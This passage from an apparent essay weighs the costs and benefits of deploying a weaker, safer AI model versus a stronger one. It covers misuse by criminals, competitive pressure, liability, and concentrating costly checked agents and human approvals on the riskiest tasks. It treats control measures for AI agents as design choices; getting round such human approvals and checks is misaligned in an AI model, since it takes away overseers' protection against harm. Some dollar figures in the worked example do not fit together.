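The argument that criminals could use another model instead has more force for a developer deciding whether to release a model they could misuse. If criminals would do $10 million of damage a year with the developer's model, but could do $8 million with a rival's, withholding it prevents only $2 million of damage a year. The developer should count that $2 million as the benefit of withholding the model, while bearing in mind that its rivals can make the same argument for releasing theirs.

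Competition can also discourage firms from choosing the safer model. If strangers bear all the harm in the invoice example, the large model is worth $93 per task to the firm that uses it, and the small one is worth $84.50. A firm that counts the harm and chooses the small model gives rivals that use the large one an advantage of $8.50 per task. Liability would remove that advantage, because each firm would pay for the harm its model causes.

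### Paying for safety on a few tasks

A firm may be able to take extra precautions only on its riskiest tasks, instead of choosing between a strong, dangerous model and a weaker, safer one for all its work. The post *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?* proposes reserving expensive, carefully checked agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If these agents cost 100 times as much per task and handle 0.1% of tasks, the total bill rises by about 10%. If they handle 1% of tasks, it almost doubles.

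Someone has to pick out the dangerous tasks, and a commenter on the post asked what would put a task in the top 1%. The reply's example was work on a live database, especially one belonging to a nuclear weapons programme. The post also suggests designing work so that the dangerous steps happen in one place, just as companies let only a few trusted employees use the bank account.

Mistakes in sorting dangerous tasks from harmless ones can use up the savings. Suppose a firm has a million tasks that normally cost $1 each, and 1,000 of them are dangerous. If it finds all 1,000 and spends $100 on each, the total is about $1.1 million. If it also flags 1% of the harmless tasks by mistake, the total rises to about $2.1 million. Missing dangerous tasks is worse, because they get no extra protection. But a firm can often sort by a simple rule, such as treating every payment above a certain size as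 dangerous.

In the invoice example, suppose all the large model's harm comes from the 1% of tasks that involve such payments. A person could approve each of these for $20, or 20 cents per task averaged over all tasks. If the approvals stopped 90% of the remaining harm, the harm term would fall from $25 to $2.50 and the large model would be worth $90.30, almost $10 more than the small model. The firm would not have to restrict the agent's ordinary work.

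### When the argument works

The fair comparison is therefore between the weaker model and the stronger one with the best safeguards the firm can afford. The weaker model is the better choice if those safeguards can't remove the stronger model's extra harm at a reasonable price, and that harm outweighs the value of the successes the firm gives up. This is most likely for an agent that does work of modest value but needs broad access, when the weaker model lacks the skill to do the worst damage or its bad acts are much easier to stop. The weaker model should also stay ahead under plausible changes in the estimates, and its $12.50 lead in the original example is only just large enough for that.

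The argument for a less capable model usually fails when the model is used as a filter, unless the stronger model misses the same cases as the less capable one. When the model is used as an adviser, the argument works mainly if errors are very expensive and the firm can't get people to check a stronger model's output properly. The argument also fails when the only evidence that the less capable model has a smaller harm term is its size.
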